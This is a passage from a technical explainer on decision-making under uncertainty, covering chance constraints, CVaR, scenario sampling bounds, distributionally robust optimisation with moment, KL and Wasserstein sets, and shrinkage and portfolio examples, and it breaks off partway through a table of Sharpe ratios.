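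Choosing α is also difficult because it involves an implicit judgement about how bad failure would be. In the supplier's problem, a 25% cap on the chance of a shortage leads to the same purchase as the stochastic program. If the top-up price doubles to $400, the appropriate cap falls to 12.5%, but the constraint stays at 25% unless the supplier changes it. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, which compares the two methods, concludes that chance-constrained programming is "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and that users seldom apply it with enough care. This objection is strong where corrections have a market price but weaker where nobody can price the failure, although the planner must still justify choosing 1% over 0.1%.

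### Wind power on a crowded grid

Grid operators set the output of power stations every fifteen minutes to an hour, using a program that minimises cost for a forecast of demand. When wind farms produce more or less than forecast, other generators adjust their output in preset proportions to compensate. The resulting power flows can push a transmission line above its rating, which heats it. A line that stays too hot for long enough will sag and shut off, and the loss of several important lines can start a chain of failures.

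Bienstock, Chertkov and Harnett (2012), in *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow*, put a chance constraint on every transmission line. Their program also chooses how much of the error in the wind forecast each generator should offset, so the plan affects both the average flow on a line and the size of its fluctuations. It can assign corrections to generators whose response puts less strain on the busiest lines. If the forecast errors are independent and normally distributed, each line's constraint takes the form derived above.

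They simulated the Polish grid with wind supplying 20% of the power. Under the standard program, two lines were overloaded half of the time and another line a third of the time. The chance-constrained plan cut the largest overload probability by a factor of 200 and cost less than 1% more. A uniform margin did not work as well. On a smaller test grid with 30% wind, the standard program still overloaded five lines more than 5% of the time, even with a 10% buffer on the line limits.

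On one version of the Polish grid, a commercial solver ran for almost an hour without finding an acceptable plan. The researchers instead solved a simpler problem, found the constraint that its solution violated most, added a linear approximation of that constraint and repeated the process. Few constraints mattered, and a typical case took about 20 seconds on a laptop.

Bienstock and colleagues then tested the effect of errors in the wind forecasts, using the grid of the US Pacific Northwest and a target risk of 2.27% per line, which corresponds to a margin of two standard deviations. A 25% error in the standard deviation of the wind raised the largest risk to just under 6%. The normal formula gives a similar figure, 5.5%, because two assumed standard deviations are then only 1.6 true ones. A 25% error in the mean raised the risk to as much as 15%.

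They also replaced the normal errors with seven other distributions of similar spread. Depending on the distribution, the largest risk ranged from 1.3% to 4.6%, with the most lopsided one giving the highest. Some of the heavy-tailed distributions gave a lower risk than the normal one. This is reassuring for a 2% target, but two standard deviations are not far into the tail. When the limit is four standard deviations out, logistic errors, one of the seven types, exceed it 22 times as often as normal errors.

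### When a mixture of two safe plans is unsafe

With normally distributed errors and a risk below 50%, the chance constraint is convex, so any mixture of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. Solvers rely on this property. If the objective is convex too, a plan that no small change can improve is the best plan overall.

Many chance constraints are not convex. Suppose an investor accepts at most a 5% chance of losing money and can buy two bonds, each with an independent 4% chance of becoming worthless. Ignoring interest, putting all the money into either bond satisfies the limit, but splitting it equally violates the limit because the chance that at least one bond becomes worthless is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%. The limit allows a plan with a 4% chance of losing everything but rules out the diversified plan, which has only a 0.16% chance of losing everything.

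Even when a chance constraint is convex, it is practical only if the solver can calculate the probability of failure. Nemirovski and Shapiro point out that this calculation can be intractable even for errors spread evenly over a box, where the set of acceptable plans is convex. They call the combination of convexity and easy calculation a "rare commodity". Simulation can estimate the probability for one plan, but it takes a lot of computation when α is small.

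### Averaging the worst cases

In finance, a portfolio's value at risk is the loss it exceeds with probability α. A chance constraint on losses is therefore a limit on value at risk. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases. It is never smaller than value at risk, so a planner who keeps CVaR below the limit also satisfies the chance constraint.

If the investor puts all the money in one of the two bonds, the worst 5% of cases consist of a 4% chance of losing $100 and a 1% chance of losing nothing, for an average loss of $80. If the money is split between the bonds, the worst 5% consist of a 0.16% chance of losing $100 and a 4.84% chance of losing $50, for an average loss of $51.60. The split is therefore less risky by CVaR but riskier by value at risk, which is $50 for the split and zero for the single bond.

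Computing CVaR seems to require finding the value at risk first and then averaging the losses beyond it. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that a single minimisation does both. For a random loss L,

CVaR = min over t of { t + (1/α) E[max(L − t, 0)] }.

For a loss L with a continuous distribution, this works because raising t increases the first term at rate 1 and reduces the second at a rate equal to the probability that L exceeds t, divided by α. The two rates balance when that probability equals α, which makes t the value at risk. The second term is then the average amount by which the worst losses exceed t, so adding t gives the average of those losses. The formula also works when the distribution has jumps. For the split bonds, t = 50 gives 50 + (0.0016 × 50)/0.05 = 51.6.

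The planner can minimise over t and the plan x together. With N equally likely scenarios and a loss Lₖ(x) in scenario k, the problem is

minimise t + (1/αN) Σ uₖ subject to uₖ ≥ Lₖ(x) − t and uₖ ≥ 0.

If the losses and the other constraints are linear in x, this is a linear program, whatever distribution the scenarios come from. The same expression can be used as a constraint in a problem with a different objective.

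The probability that a constraint fails is the average of a step function that equals 0 when the constraint holds and 1 when it fails. If a convex function is never below the step, its average is at least as large as that probability, so capping the function's average also caps the probability. Among the convex functions of this kind that Nemirovski and Shapiro consider, the tightest is a ramp that stays at zero and then rises in a straight line, and it leads to the CVaR constraint.

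On the 100-megawatt line, the substitute keeps the average flow in the worst 1% of cases within capacity, but it still lowers the schedule from 88.4 to 86.7 megawatts, and the true risk of overload falls from 1% to about 0.4%. When losses are normally distributed, changing the risk measure may not change the plan. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that, in this case, an investor who requires a given average return gets the same portfolio from minimising CVaR, value at risk or variance, as long as the return requirement is binding. CVaR matters most when losses are lopsided or have heavy tails.

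Those are also the cases where CVaR is hardest to estimate. With 1,000 days of data, the average of the worst 1% of losses depends on only ten days. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, accept that value at risk is the more stable estimate and that CVaR can do worse on new data if the planner has modelled the tail badly. Their advice depends on whether the planner trusts the tail estimates, but a planner with poor estimates of extreme losses may still have good reason to fear those losses. CVaR also equals the highest average loss across a certain set of reweighted versions of the loss distribution, which connects it to distributionally robust optimisation.

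### Learning the constraint from samples

The scenario approach uses random samples to avoid calculating the probability. The planner draws N samples of the data and requires the constraint to hold in every one. This produces a robust problem whose uncertainty set is the list of samples. The planner must be able to draw from the distribution but does not need to know it.

The sampled plan can still fail on new data more often than the planner wants. Calafiore and Campi worked out how many samples are enough, in a result that Nemirovski and Shapiro quote. Suppose the constraint is convex in the plan, which has n decision variables. Under mild further conditions, the optimal sampled plan meets the chance constraint with probability at least 1 − δ if

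N ≥ (2n/α) ln(12/α) + (2/α) ln(2/δ) + 2n.

Here δ is the chance of drawing an unrepresentative set of samples. Reducing it adds few samples, because it appears only inside a logarithm. Reducing the accepted risk α or increasing the number of variables n adds many more. With 200 variables, a 1% risk and 99% confidence, the formula requires 285,063 samples. In 2008 Campi and Garatti proved a sharper bound, which lowers the number to about 23,400.

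Much of the need for extra samples comes from using the same samples to choose the plan and to check it. For a plan fixed in advance, 459 samples without a failure are enough to show, with 99% confidence, that the risk is below 1%, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. An optimiser picks the best-scoring plan that passes on the sampled cases, and with more variables it has more ways to fit chance features of the sample. This is the optimizer's curse again, but here the formula allows for it.

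The guarantee requires independent samples from the distribution that will generate the real data. Historical records seldom contain tens of thousands of independent cases. A simulation can supply them, but then the guarantee applies only to the simulated distribution. For very small risks, Nemirovski and Shapiro prefer formulas that bound the probability directly, because the size of the resulting problem does not grow as α shrinks. The ellipsoidal bound is one of these formulas, and the others also assume that the errors are independent.

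### Losses beyond the limit

A chance constraint limits how likely a plan is to fail, but not how badly it fails. Bienstock and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their work. A power line overheats faster under a larger overload, and the danger grows the longer it stays hot. They call their constraint a "static proxy" for a limit on the share of time a line spends above its rating.

An optimiser can exploit the fact that value at risk ignores the size of losses beyond its cutoff. Sarykalin and colleagues give the example of "naked" options, contracts that a trader sells without holding anything to cover the payout. The trader collects a fee and usually owes nothing, but occasionally owes a great deal. If the chance of a payout is 0.5%, the possible loss does not appear in a 1% value at risk, however large it is. A program that maximises income under a limit on value at risk will therefore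 favour such contracts.

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out how an investor behaves under such a limit. Their investor trades continuously, knows all the probabilities and maximises the expected utility of wealth at a future date. The limit requires wealth to stay above a floor with probability at least 1 − α. The investor can buy protection against any market outcome, but protection against a crash costs the most relative to the crash's probability.

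The best strategy divides the outcomes into three groups. In good markets, the investor behaves much like someone without a limit. In moderately bad markets, the investor buys just enough protection to end exactly at the floor. In the worst markets, which have a total probability of exactly α, the investor buys no protection, because the limit allows failure with that probability and these failures are the most expensive to prevent. Paying for protection in the middle group leaves less money for the other two, so the investor ends up poorer in a crash than with no limit.

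The limit can also encourage gambling partway through the investment period. When markets have fallen and the investor is close to the boundary between the protected and unprotected outcomes, the best strategy may be to hold more shares than an investor without a limit would. This is because a recovery would lift wealth back to the floor, while the extra loss from a further fall would occur in cases where the limit already permits losses.

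Basak and Shapiro compared the value-at-risk strategy with two others across a range of investors, time horizons and limits. In the worst markets, its losses were 1–10% larger than with no limit. They were often two to ten times as large as under a strategy that limits expected losses, weighted by the cost of insuring against them. This ratio depends on how tight the expected-loss limit is, and in a few cases the two strategies did about equally well. The ranking was still consistent, because limiting the expected loss gives the investor a reason to buy some protection against a crash.

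This result holds even when the probabilities are correct and the investor satisfies the limit exactly, so better data would not change the strategy. If the regulator wants to prevent ruinous losses, a limit on their frequency misspecifies that goal, and the error is in the safeguard itself.

CVaR closes this gap only for losses that appear in the scenarios. A disaster with a probability of one in 10,000 will be missing from a set of 1,000 random scenarios about 90% of the time. When it is missing, minimising CVaR over those scenarios does not penalise a plan for failing in that disaster, and will select that plan if it does slightly better everywhere else.

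### The change in banking rules

Basak and Shapiro note that, from January 1998, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision allowed large banks to use value at risk to calculate the capital they must hold against market losses. The Committee, which sets standards for national regulators to adopt, set value at risk at the loss that a bank would exceed 1% of the time.

In January 2016 the Committee published a standard, revised in 2019, that replaces this measure with expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, over the worst 2.5% of cases. When losses are normally distributed, the old measure is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and the new one is 2.34, so the change makes almost no difference. A bank whose losses have heavier tails generally needs more capital under the new measure. The new measure applies only to banks that use their own risk models, and regulators still test those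 models by counting the days on which losses exceed value at risk.

Adoption of the new market-risk rules has been slow and uneven. Canada and Japan had begun to apply them by 2024. In 2025 the European Union postponed its start to January 2027, and the United States had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025.

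## Distributionally robust optimisation

A chance constraint or a limit on CVaR is only as good as the probability distribution behind it, and planners usually have to estimate that distribution. In distributionally robust optimisation, the planner instead works with an ambiguity set, a set of distributions any of which might be the true one. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest average loss under the least favourable distribution in the set:

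minimise over x the largest value of E_Q[ ℓ(x, ζ) ] over all Q in A,

where ℓ(x, ζ) is the loss of plan x under data ζ, and A is the ambiguity set. If A contains a single distribution, this is an ordinary stochastic program. If A contains every distribution on an uncertainty set, it is worst-case robust optimisation, because one of those distributions puts all its probability on the worst point.

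The word "ambiguity" comes from economics, where it means uncertainty about probabilities. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, people can bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls or on one with an unknown mixture. Many prefer the known urn whichever colour wins, although no single guess about the unknown mixture would make that urn the worse bet for both colours. Kuhn and colleagues, in their 2024 survey, cite this preference in support of the min-max rule. The preference shows that the rule resembles how people choose, but whether it leads to good decisions depends on the ambiguity set.

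### Scarf's inventory problem

Herbert Scarf published the first well-known problem of this kind in 1958, in which a seller must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. The electricity supplier who buys power a day ahead for $50 or on the day for $200 faces the same problem. Demand is equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120 megawatt-hours, so its mean is 100 and its standard deviation is 16.3. Suppose the supplier knows these two numbers but not the three possible demands.

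If the supplier orders q, the shortage is D − q when demand D exceeds q, and zero otherwise. Scarf's solution relies on a bound that *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) restates. For any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

average shortage ≤ ½ [ √(σ² + (q − μ)²) − (q − μ) ].

The bound holds because the shortage is half the sum of |D − q| and D − q. The average of D − q is μ − q, and the average of |D − q| is at most the square root of the average of (D − q)², which is √(σ² + (q − μ)²). The bound is exact when demand takes only two values, equally far above and below q.

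With an advance price c and a top-up price r, minimising the advance cost plus r times this bound gives

q* = μ + (σ/2) [ √((r − c)/c) − √(c/(r − c)) ].

The supplier should order 109.4. Under the least favourable distribution for that order, demand is 90.6 with probability 0.75 and 128.3 with probability 0.25. Ordering 109.4 keeps the average cost to at most $6,414 whatever the distribution, while an order of 120 could cost $6,582 on average.

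This protection can be almost free. If demand is normally distributed, the best order is 111.0, and Scarf's order costs only $5 more on average. But with the three original demands, the best order is 120, and Scarf's costs $176 more. The robust order is smaller than the best one here because ordering too much also wastes money.

Following Scarf's formula becomes expensive when shortages are very costly, because it requires much larger orders. *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (2018) reproduces Scarf's comparison of his formula with the one for roughly normal demand, using a mean and variance of 50. If a shortage is so costly that the seller should meet demand 99% of the time, the formula for normal demand gives an order of 66 and Scarf's gives 85. The extra stock protects the seller against demand distributions that have the same mean and variance but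 much heavier tails than the normal distribution.

At the other extreme, the robust order can be zero. *Time (in)consistency of multistage distributionally robust inventory models with moment constraints* (2013) gives the exact condition. At the supplier's prices, the robust order is zero when the standard deviation of demand is more than 1.73 times the mean. Demand could then be zero more than three-quarters of the time, with rare and very large peaks, so even the first unit might not be worth buying in advance.

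Scarf's ambiguity set is a moment set, which restricts averages such as the mean and variance and leaves everything else open. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, object that planners rarely know the exact moments and nothing else, and more often have past observations or no data at all. *A note on compact and σ-compact subsets of probability measures* (2023) answers part of this objection by showing that Scarf's rule remains valid when the seller knows only a range for the mean and an upper limit on the variance. The rest of the objection still applies, because even with unlimited data a moment set contains every distribution with the true moments, so the extra caution never disappears.

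### Reweighting the recorded losses

Planners with data can calculate how high the average loss would be if bad cases were more common than in the record. CVaR is one such calculation. Suppose a plan's four recorded losses are 1, 2, 3 and 10, which average 4 when each has a weight of one quarter. If each weight can rise to at most twice its original value, the highest average comes from putting half the weight on 10 and half on 3. That average is 6.5, which is also the average of the worst half of the losses, or CVaR with α = ½.

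In general, CVaR is the largest value of E[wL] over all reweightings w that lie between 0 and 1/α and average one. The minimisation formula for CVaR follows from this definition. For any number t and any permitted w,

E[wL] = t + E[w(L − t)] ≤ t + (1/α) E[max(L − t, 0)].

The inequality holds because the least favourable w gives the full weight 1/α to losses above t and none to losses below it. The best t makes the two sides equal. In the example, t = 3 gives 3 + 2 × 7/4 = 6.5.

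A planner who minimises CVaR therefore already hedges over many distributions. The same holds for every "coherent" risk measure. These measures satisfy a few axioms, one of which is that combining two positions never creates extra risk. Kuhn and colleagues cite the theorem that, under a mild continuity condition, each of these measures equals a worst-case average over some set of distributions. Value at risk is not coherent, as the example of the two bonds showed.

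#### Divergence balls

A divergence ball limits the total amount of reweighting instead of capping each weight. The most common measure of this total is the KL divergence. If the recorded cases have probabilities pᵢ and the alternative distribution gives them qᵢ, the divergence is Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ). It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The ball of radius r contains every distribution with a divergence of at most r from the recorded one.

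Finding the worst average in the ball looks like a search over all distributions, but duality reduces it to a search over one number:

worst-case average = min over λ > 0 of { λr + λ ln E[exp(L/λ)] },

where the average on the right uses the recorded probabilities. The formula is a special case of a general result for divergence balls in the survey by Kuhn and colleagues. The least favourable distribution multiplies each recorded probability by exp(L/λ) and rescales the results to add up to one. A small λ puts nearly all the weight on the largest loss, and a large λ hardly changes the weights.

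For the losses 1, 2, 3 and 10, a radius of 0.075 gives a λ of about 10. The weights become 17%, 19%, 21% and 43%, and the weighted average loss rises from 4 to 5.44. When the radius is small, the worst case is close to the mean plus √(2r) standard deviations, which gives 5.37 here. A small KL ball therefore acts much like a penalty on the variability of losses.

Because a KL ball only reweights recorded outcomes, a loss of 50 that is possible but missing from the record has zero probability under every distribution in the ball, however large the radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, point out that a KL ball around a finite sample therefore never contains the true distribution if that distribution is continuous. Other divergences allow unseen outcomes, but Gao and Kleywegt note that with some of these,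 how much probability can move to an outcome does not depend on how extreme it is.

KL divergence also ignores how similar two outcomes are. Gao and Kleywegt illustrate this with a photograph and a low-contrast copy of it, which they compare by the number of pixels at each shade of grey. The divergence of the original from the copy is 5.05, but the divergence of a version too dark to show much detail is only 2.33. Any KL ball around the copy that includes the original therefore also includes the dark version. This happens because the divergence compares the pixel counts one shade at a time, regardless of how close the shades are to each other.

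### Wasserstein balls

The Wasserstein distance measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. In its simplest form, work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by the distance it travels. In the photograph example, the true image is 30.7 from the copy and the dark one is 84.0, so a ball centred on the copy can include the true image and exclude the dark one.

For the supplier's three recorded demands, a Wasserstein ball with a radius of 5 megawatt-hours allows every demand to be 5 higher, or 1% of the probability to move 500 higher. The ball therefore covers both small measurement errors and rare extremes absent from the data.

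Duality again makes the worst case manageable. For N recorded points ζᵢ and a radius ε,

worst-case average = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γε + (1/N) Σ max over z of [ ℓ(z) − γ|z − ζᵢ| ] }.

Here γ sets the penalty for moving probability. Each recorded point moves to wherever the loss minus this penalty is greatest. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that, for many useful loss functions, the calculation becomes a finite convex program, and sometimes a linear one. Earlier methods relied on slow global searches with no guarantee of finding the optimum.

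A Wasserstein hedge does not always change the decision. Each extra megawatt-hour of demand costs the supplier at most $200, whatever the order. If demand has no upper limit, a radius of 5 adds 5 × $200 = $1,000 to the worst-case average cost of every order. An order of 120 is therefore still the best, but its estimated cost rises from $6,000 to $7,000.

Suppose the supplier also knows that demand cannot exceed 130. An order of 130 then costs $6,500 in every case, while the worst-case average cost of an order of 120 is $6,778. With the same radius, the supplier now orders 130. Whether the hedge changes the plan therefore depends on facts about the problem as well as on the radius.

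### When a hedge equals a penalty

In machine learning, regularisation means adding a penalty for complicated models to the average error on the training data. Practitioners used such penalties long before anyone derived them from ambiguity sets. In some cases, regularisation and distributionally robust optimisation are exactly equivalent.

Take a model that predicts a number y as w·x, a weighted sum of inputs x. Its loss is L(w·x − y), where L is convex and has a steepest slope of K. Suppose the inputs may contain errors of any size but the recorded outputs y are correct. As Kuhn and colleagues show in their 2019 tutorial, minimising the worst-case average loss over a Wasserstein ball of radius ε is then the same as minimising

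average training loss + εK‖w‖*.

The last factor, ‖w‖*, measures the size of the weights. If the planner measures an input error by its largest component, ‖w‖* is the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is the penalty used in lasso regression.

Moving an input changes the prediction by at most ‖w‖* times the distance moved, and therefore the loss by at most K‖w‖* times that distance. The average movement is at most ε, so the expected loss increases by at most εK‖w‖*. If the loss is convex, moving a tiny amount of probability very far in the worst direction brings the increase arbitrarily close to this bound.

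For example, suppose two instruments measure almost the same thing. One model gives them weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and has an average absolute error of 1.0. Another gives them weights of 10 and −9 and has an error of 0.9. With ε = 0.05, the hedged scores are 1.0 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.05 and 0.9 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.85. The penalty rules out the second model because, like the fragile antenna design, it relies on two large terms that nearly cancel.

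For squared errors, the equality holds only if the planner uses a distance based on squared movements and adds the penalty to the root-mean-square error before squaring the sum. If the inputs have known limits, the penalty may overstate the worst case. If the recorded outputs can also be wrong, the problem is no longer equivalent to this simple penalty. For any loss with a limited slope, the average loss plus ε times the steepest slope is still an upper bound on the worst case.

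The tutorial suggests that the success of regularisation "fuels hope" for Wasserstein methods more widely. That success is good evidence for penalties of this form, but weaker evidence for using the worst-case theory to set their size, because practitioners usually choose the size by testing several values on held-out data.

### What the guarantee covers

Suppose the ambiguity set contains the true distribution. The true average loss of any plan is then no higher than its worst-case average, because the true distribution is one of those in the comparison. If a set built from data contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − η, then with at least that probability,

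true average loss of the chosen plan ≤ optimal value of the robust problem.

The bound holds for all plans at once, so it remains valid even when the planner uses the same data to build the set and choose the plan. This protects the forecast against the optimizer's curse. According to the 2019 tutorial, nominal problems "over-promise and under-deliver", while distributionally robust ones do the opposite.

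The guarantee sets an upper bound on the loss but does not ensure a better plan. Scarf's order cost $176 more than the best one even though the true distribution was in the ambiguity set. As with the scenario approach, the guarantee also usually requires the data to be independent draws from the future distribution, so it can fail if demand shifts. Enlarging an ambiguity set, like enlarging an uncertainty set, cannot correct a specification error, because the loss function stays the same.

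### Choosing the radius

If the radius is too small, the guarantee fails, and if it is too large, the planner guards against distributions that the data make very unlikely. A statistical theorem gives a radius at which a Wasserstein ball contains the true distribution with a chosen probability. With N observations of m uncertain quantities, that radius shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/m) when m is more than two. The theorem requires extreme values to be very rare, which excludes many heavy-tailed losses.

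This rate is slow when the number of uncertain quantities, m, is large. Halving the radius takes 2ᵐ times as much data, or 1,024 times as much for ten quantities. With 50 quantities, going from one observation to 1,000 reduces the radius by only 13%, ignoring constant factors. Better statistical methods cannot remove the problem, because N points are too few to represent a distribution spread over many dimensions. Even the best possible choice of N points approaches the true distribution no faster than this.

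The guarantee holds if the ball contains the true distribution, but this is not necessary. The planner needs a reliable bound on the losses of the available plans, and the ball can miss the true distribution in ways that do not affect those losses. For continuous data and a smooth family of loss functions, the 2019 tutorial cites a result that a radius of order √(ln m / N) is enough for a similar guarantee. With m = 50 quantities and N = 1,000 observations, this expression equals 0.06, while N^(−1/m) equals 0.87.

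The 2024 survey by Kuhn and colleagues describes further results of this kind. A linear model depends on its inputs only through one weighted sum, so the relevant error is one-dimensional and the radius can shrink like N^(−1/2). For models that depend on k > 2 such sums, the rate is N^(−1/k). Other proofs reach N^(−1/2) by bounding the loss of each plan separately and then extending the bound to all plans. This extension loosens the bound by an amount that depends on how varied the plans are.

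The survey also reports a result by Blanchet and Shapiro that explains why N^(−1/2) matters. Random error in an average shrinks at this rate. If the radius shrinks faster, the hedge becomes negligible compared with the sampling error. If it shrinks at the same rate, the hedge acts like a regularisation penalty comparable in size to that error. If it shrinks more slowly, as it does under the N^(−1/m) rule, the shape of the ball affects the result more than the noise it was meant to guard against.

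A planner using a divergence ball can keep its radius fixed or shrink it as the sample size N grows. For one type of divergence ball, with a fixed radius r, the chance that the bound fails falls roughly like exp(−rN), and for large samples no other method gives a less cautious bound with that reliability. But some excess caution remains however much data the planner collects, because the ball never shrinks. A radius proportional to 1/N avoids this and gives bounds with an approximately known failure rate, even though the ball may not contain the true distribution.

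In practice, planners often choose the radius by cross-validation. They use part of the data to build a plan at each of several radii, measure the plans' losses on the rest, and keep the radius with the lowest loss. This aims directly at good performance, but the theorems above do not cover a radius chosen this way. The best radius can also shrink at a different rate from any of those above. In one problem, estimating how normally distributed quantities vary together, the radius with the lowest loss on new data shrinks like 1/N.

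#### Smaller sets and mixed objectives

A radius tuned to one decision may not suit another. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, consider planners who face several decisions under the same uncertainty and therefore want a set that contains the true distribution. They object that an ordinary Wasserstein ball limits only the total movement of probability. In the worst case, all of that movement can occur in one region, producing a distribution that would almost certainly not have generated the data.

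One method divides the space of outcomes into regions and gives each its own budget. It sets the budgets by simulating data from a class of distributions and checking how often the resulting set of distributions contains the one that generated the data. In simulations, these sets could lead to better decisions than Wasserstein balls with the same coverage. The coverage holds for the distributions in the simulated class, and the method does not yet have a finite-sample theorem of its own.

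Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, reduce the caution in a different way. Their planner minimises

(1 − θ) × average loss in the data + θ × worst-case average loss,

where θ lies between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to using a smaller ambiguity set, in which every distribution is a mixture of the recorded one and a member of the original set. They prove that, under mild conditions, some value of θ makes the optimal value of this problem an unbiased estimate of the best achievable loss. The reason is that the ordinary estimate is too low on average and the fully robust one is usually too high, so a value in between is right.

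The planner does not know that θ in advance. An unbiased estimate of the best achievable loss also underestimates the loss of the chosen plan, unless that plan is the best one.

### Results in practice

The 2024 survey refers to "ample empirical evidence" that distributionally robust decisions can outperform the alternatives, but the results depend on the set of distributions. In two studies, fully hedging against a moment set was too cautious. Gao and Kleywegt cite the first, by Wang and colleagues, in which Scarf's order performed poorly under demand patterns more likely than the two-point worst case. Tsang and Shehadeh describe the second, by Shehadeh and Tucker, on placing supplies before a disaster. There, a mixture of the robust and sample-average objectives produced a less cautious plan than the fully robust one, and a better response after the disaster than a plan based on the sample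 average alone.

The exact reformulations above do not apply to neural networks, whose losses are not convex in the weights. In one approach, Sinha and colleagues (2018) train a network on perturbed examples, with a large penalty for moving each example. If the penalty is large enough, the worst perturbation is easy to find because the function being maximised has a single peak. However, the method then protects only against small perturbations.

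Another approach is to minimise the average loss on the worst-performing group of examples, as Sagawa, Koh, Hashimoto and Liang did in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020). The ambiguity set consists of all mixtures of the groups. In one task, a network had to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where most waterbirds appeared against water. A network can score well on average by using the background, yet fail on the few waterbirds shown on land.

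Training against the worst-case weighting of the groups did little at first. A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, so the training loss is close to zero in every group and no reweighting can raise the average loss much. The failures appear only on new examples. Combining the method with a stronger penalty on the network's weights or with early stopping raised accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points across two image tasks and one language task, while average accuracy stayed high.

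In 2022, Idrissi and colleagues matched the best worst-group accuracy of more elaborate methods by simply dropping or reweighting training examples so that the groups counted equally. Both studies used networks far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so their accuracy figures do not show how much the hedge would help today. The problem of zero training loss is more general, because it arises whenever a model fits its training data perfectly. Someone also has to define the groups, and a group that nobody has identified gets no protection of its own.

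## Shrunken estimates, targets and simple rules

Planners can also hedge without specifying a set of possible data or distributions. They can correct noisy estimates before comparing them, ignore estimates that are too noisy to use, or set a target and look for the plan that can withstand the largest error and still meet it.

### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler describe their remedy for the optimizer's curse as "disciplined skepticism". The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes what options of this kind are usually worth. Suppose their true values are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation τ. A study then produces an estimate V, which equals the option's true value μ plus a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of μ given V is proportional to

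exp[ −(μ − m)²/2τ² − (V − μ)²/2σ² ].

Collecting the terms in μ gives another normal distribution, whose mean is

(m/τ² + V/σ²) / (1/τ² + 1/σ²) = m + w(V − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

This mean is the corrected estimate. It lies a fraction w of the way from the prior mean to the raw estimate, and w shrinks as the noise grows.

Suppose a company's past projects earned $5 million on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million. It can refurbish an old plant, valued at $8 million in a careful study with an error of $1 million, or build a new one, valued at $10 million in a rough study with an error of $4 million. For the refurbishment, w is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so the corrected estimate is 5 + 0.8 × 3 = $7.4 million. For the new plant, w is 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2, so the corrected estimate is 5 + 0.2 × 5 = $6 million. After the correction, the refurbishment has the higher estimate, by $1.4 million.

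If all the estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, w is the same for every option. The correction then lowers the winner's forecast without changing the ranking, so the company makes the same choice with more realistic expectations.

Choosing the highest corrected estimate does not bring the curse back. An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, but the analyst knows only the estimates. The corrected estimate is the average true value given those estimates. Since the choice also depends only on them, it provides no further information about the errors.

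This argument relies on the prior, and Ben-Haim asks where the analyst would get the probability distributions. Smith and Winkler use a hierarchical model, which can estimate the prior from the options themselves. If the average scores of 200 schools have a variance of 25, of which 16 is due to chance, the true averages have a variance of about 9, and w is about 9/25. A wrong prior still produces wrong corrections, and *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that selection may make Bayesian analysis especially sensitive to the prior.

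### Portfolios that magnify errors

Investment offers a long record of attempts to optimise from noisy estimates. In Harry Markowitz's mean-variance model of 1952, an investor chooses the weights x of the assets in a portfolio to maximise

x·μ − (γ/2) xᵀΣx,

where μ holds the expected returns above the risk-free rate, Σ holds the variances and covariances, and γ is the investor's aversion to risk. The best weights are Σ⁻¹μ/γ. In practice, the investor has to estimate μ and Σ from past returns.

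Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, argued that the method tends to "maximize the effects of errors in the input assumptions" and can do worse than an equal split. *1/N*, a 2006 draft by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, gives an example with two assets that each have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and whose returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's expected return at 9%, the model's weights become 635% for the first asset and −535% for the second. A negative weight means short selling, which is selling borrowed assets.

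The two assets move almost together, so buying one and short selling the other looks like a nearly riskless way to earn an extra 1%. The forecast return is 14.4%, but the investor earns 8% on average, with a standard deviation of 26%, compared with 20% for the equal split. As in the antenna design, the problem comes from large terms that nearly cancel.

Mark Kritzman called the charge of error maximisation hype in 2006, and Michaud (2019) defended the charge in a comment on Kritzman's paper. Kritzman argued that errors cause large misallocations mainly between close substitutes, where they do little harm. He is right about these two assets if the investor cannot sell short, because the model then puts everything into the first asset and the risk barely changes. With short selling, the positions become so large that even small differences between substitutes matter.

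### The equal split as a benchmark

The Babylonian Talmud advises people to keep a third of their wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third ready to hand. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared this kind of equal split with 14 optimising models on seven datasets of monthly returns, covering US sectors and industries, country indices, and portfolios of US shares grouped by characteristics such as company size. Each month, the researchers estimated the models' inputs from the previous 120 months, built the portfolios and recorded their returns in the following month.

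No model consistently beat the equal split on any of three measures. These were the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above the risk-free rate by its standard deviation; the certainty-equivalent return, which is the riskless return that the investor would accept instead; and turnover, the amount of trading. The draft gives these monthly Sharpe ratios:

| Data | Mean-variance with hindsight | Mean-variance on past data | Equal split |
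|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
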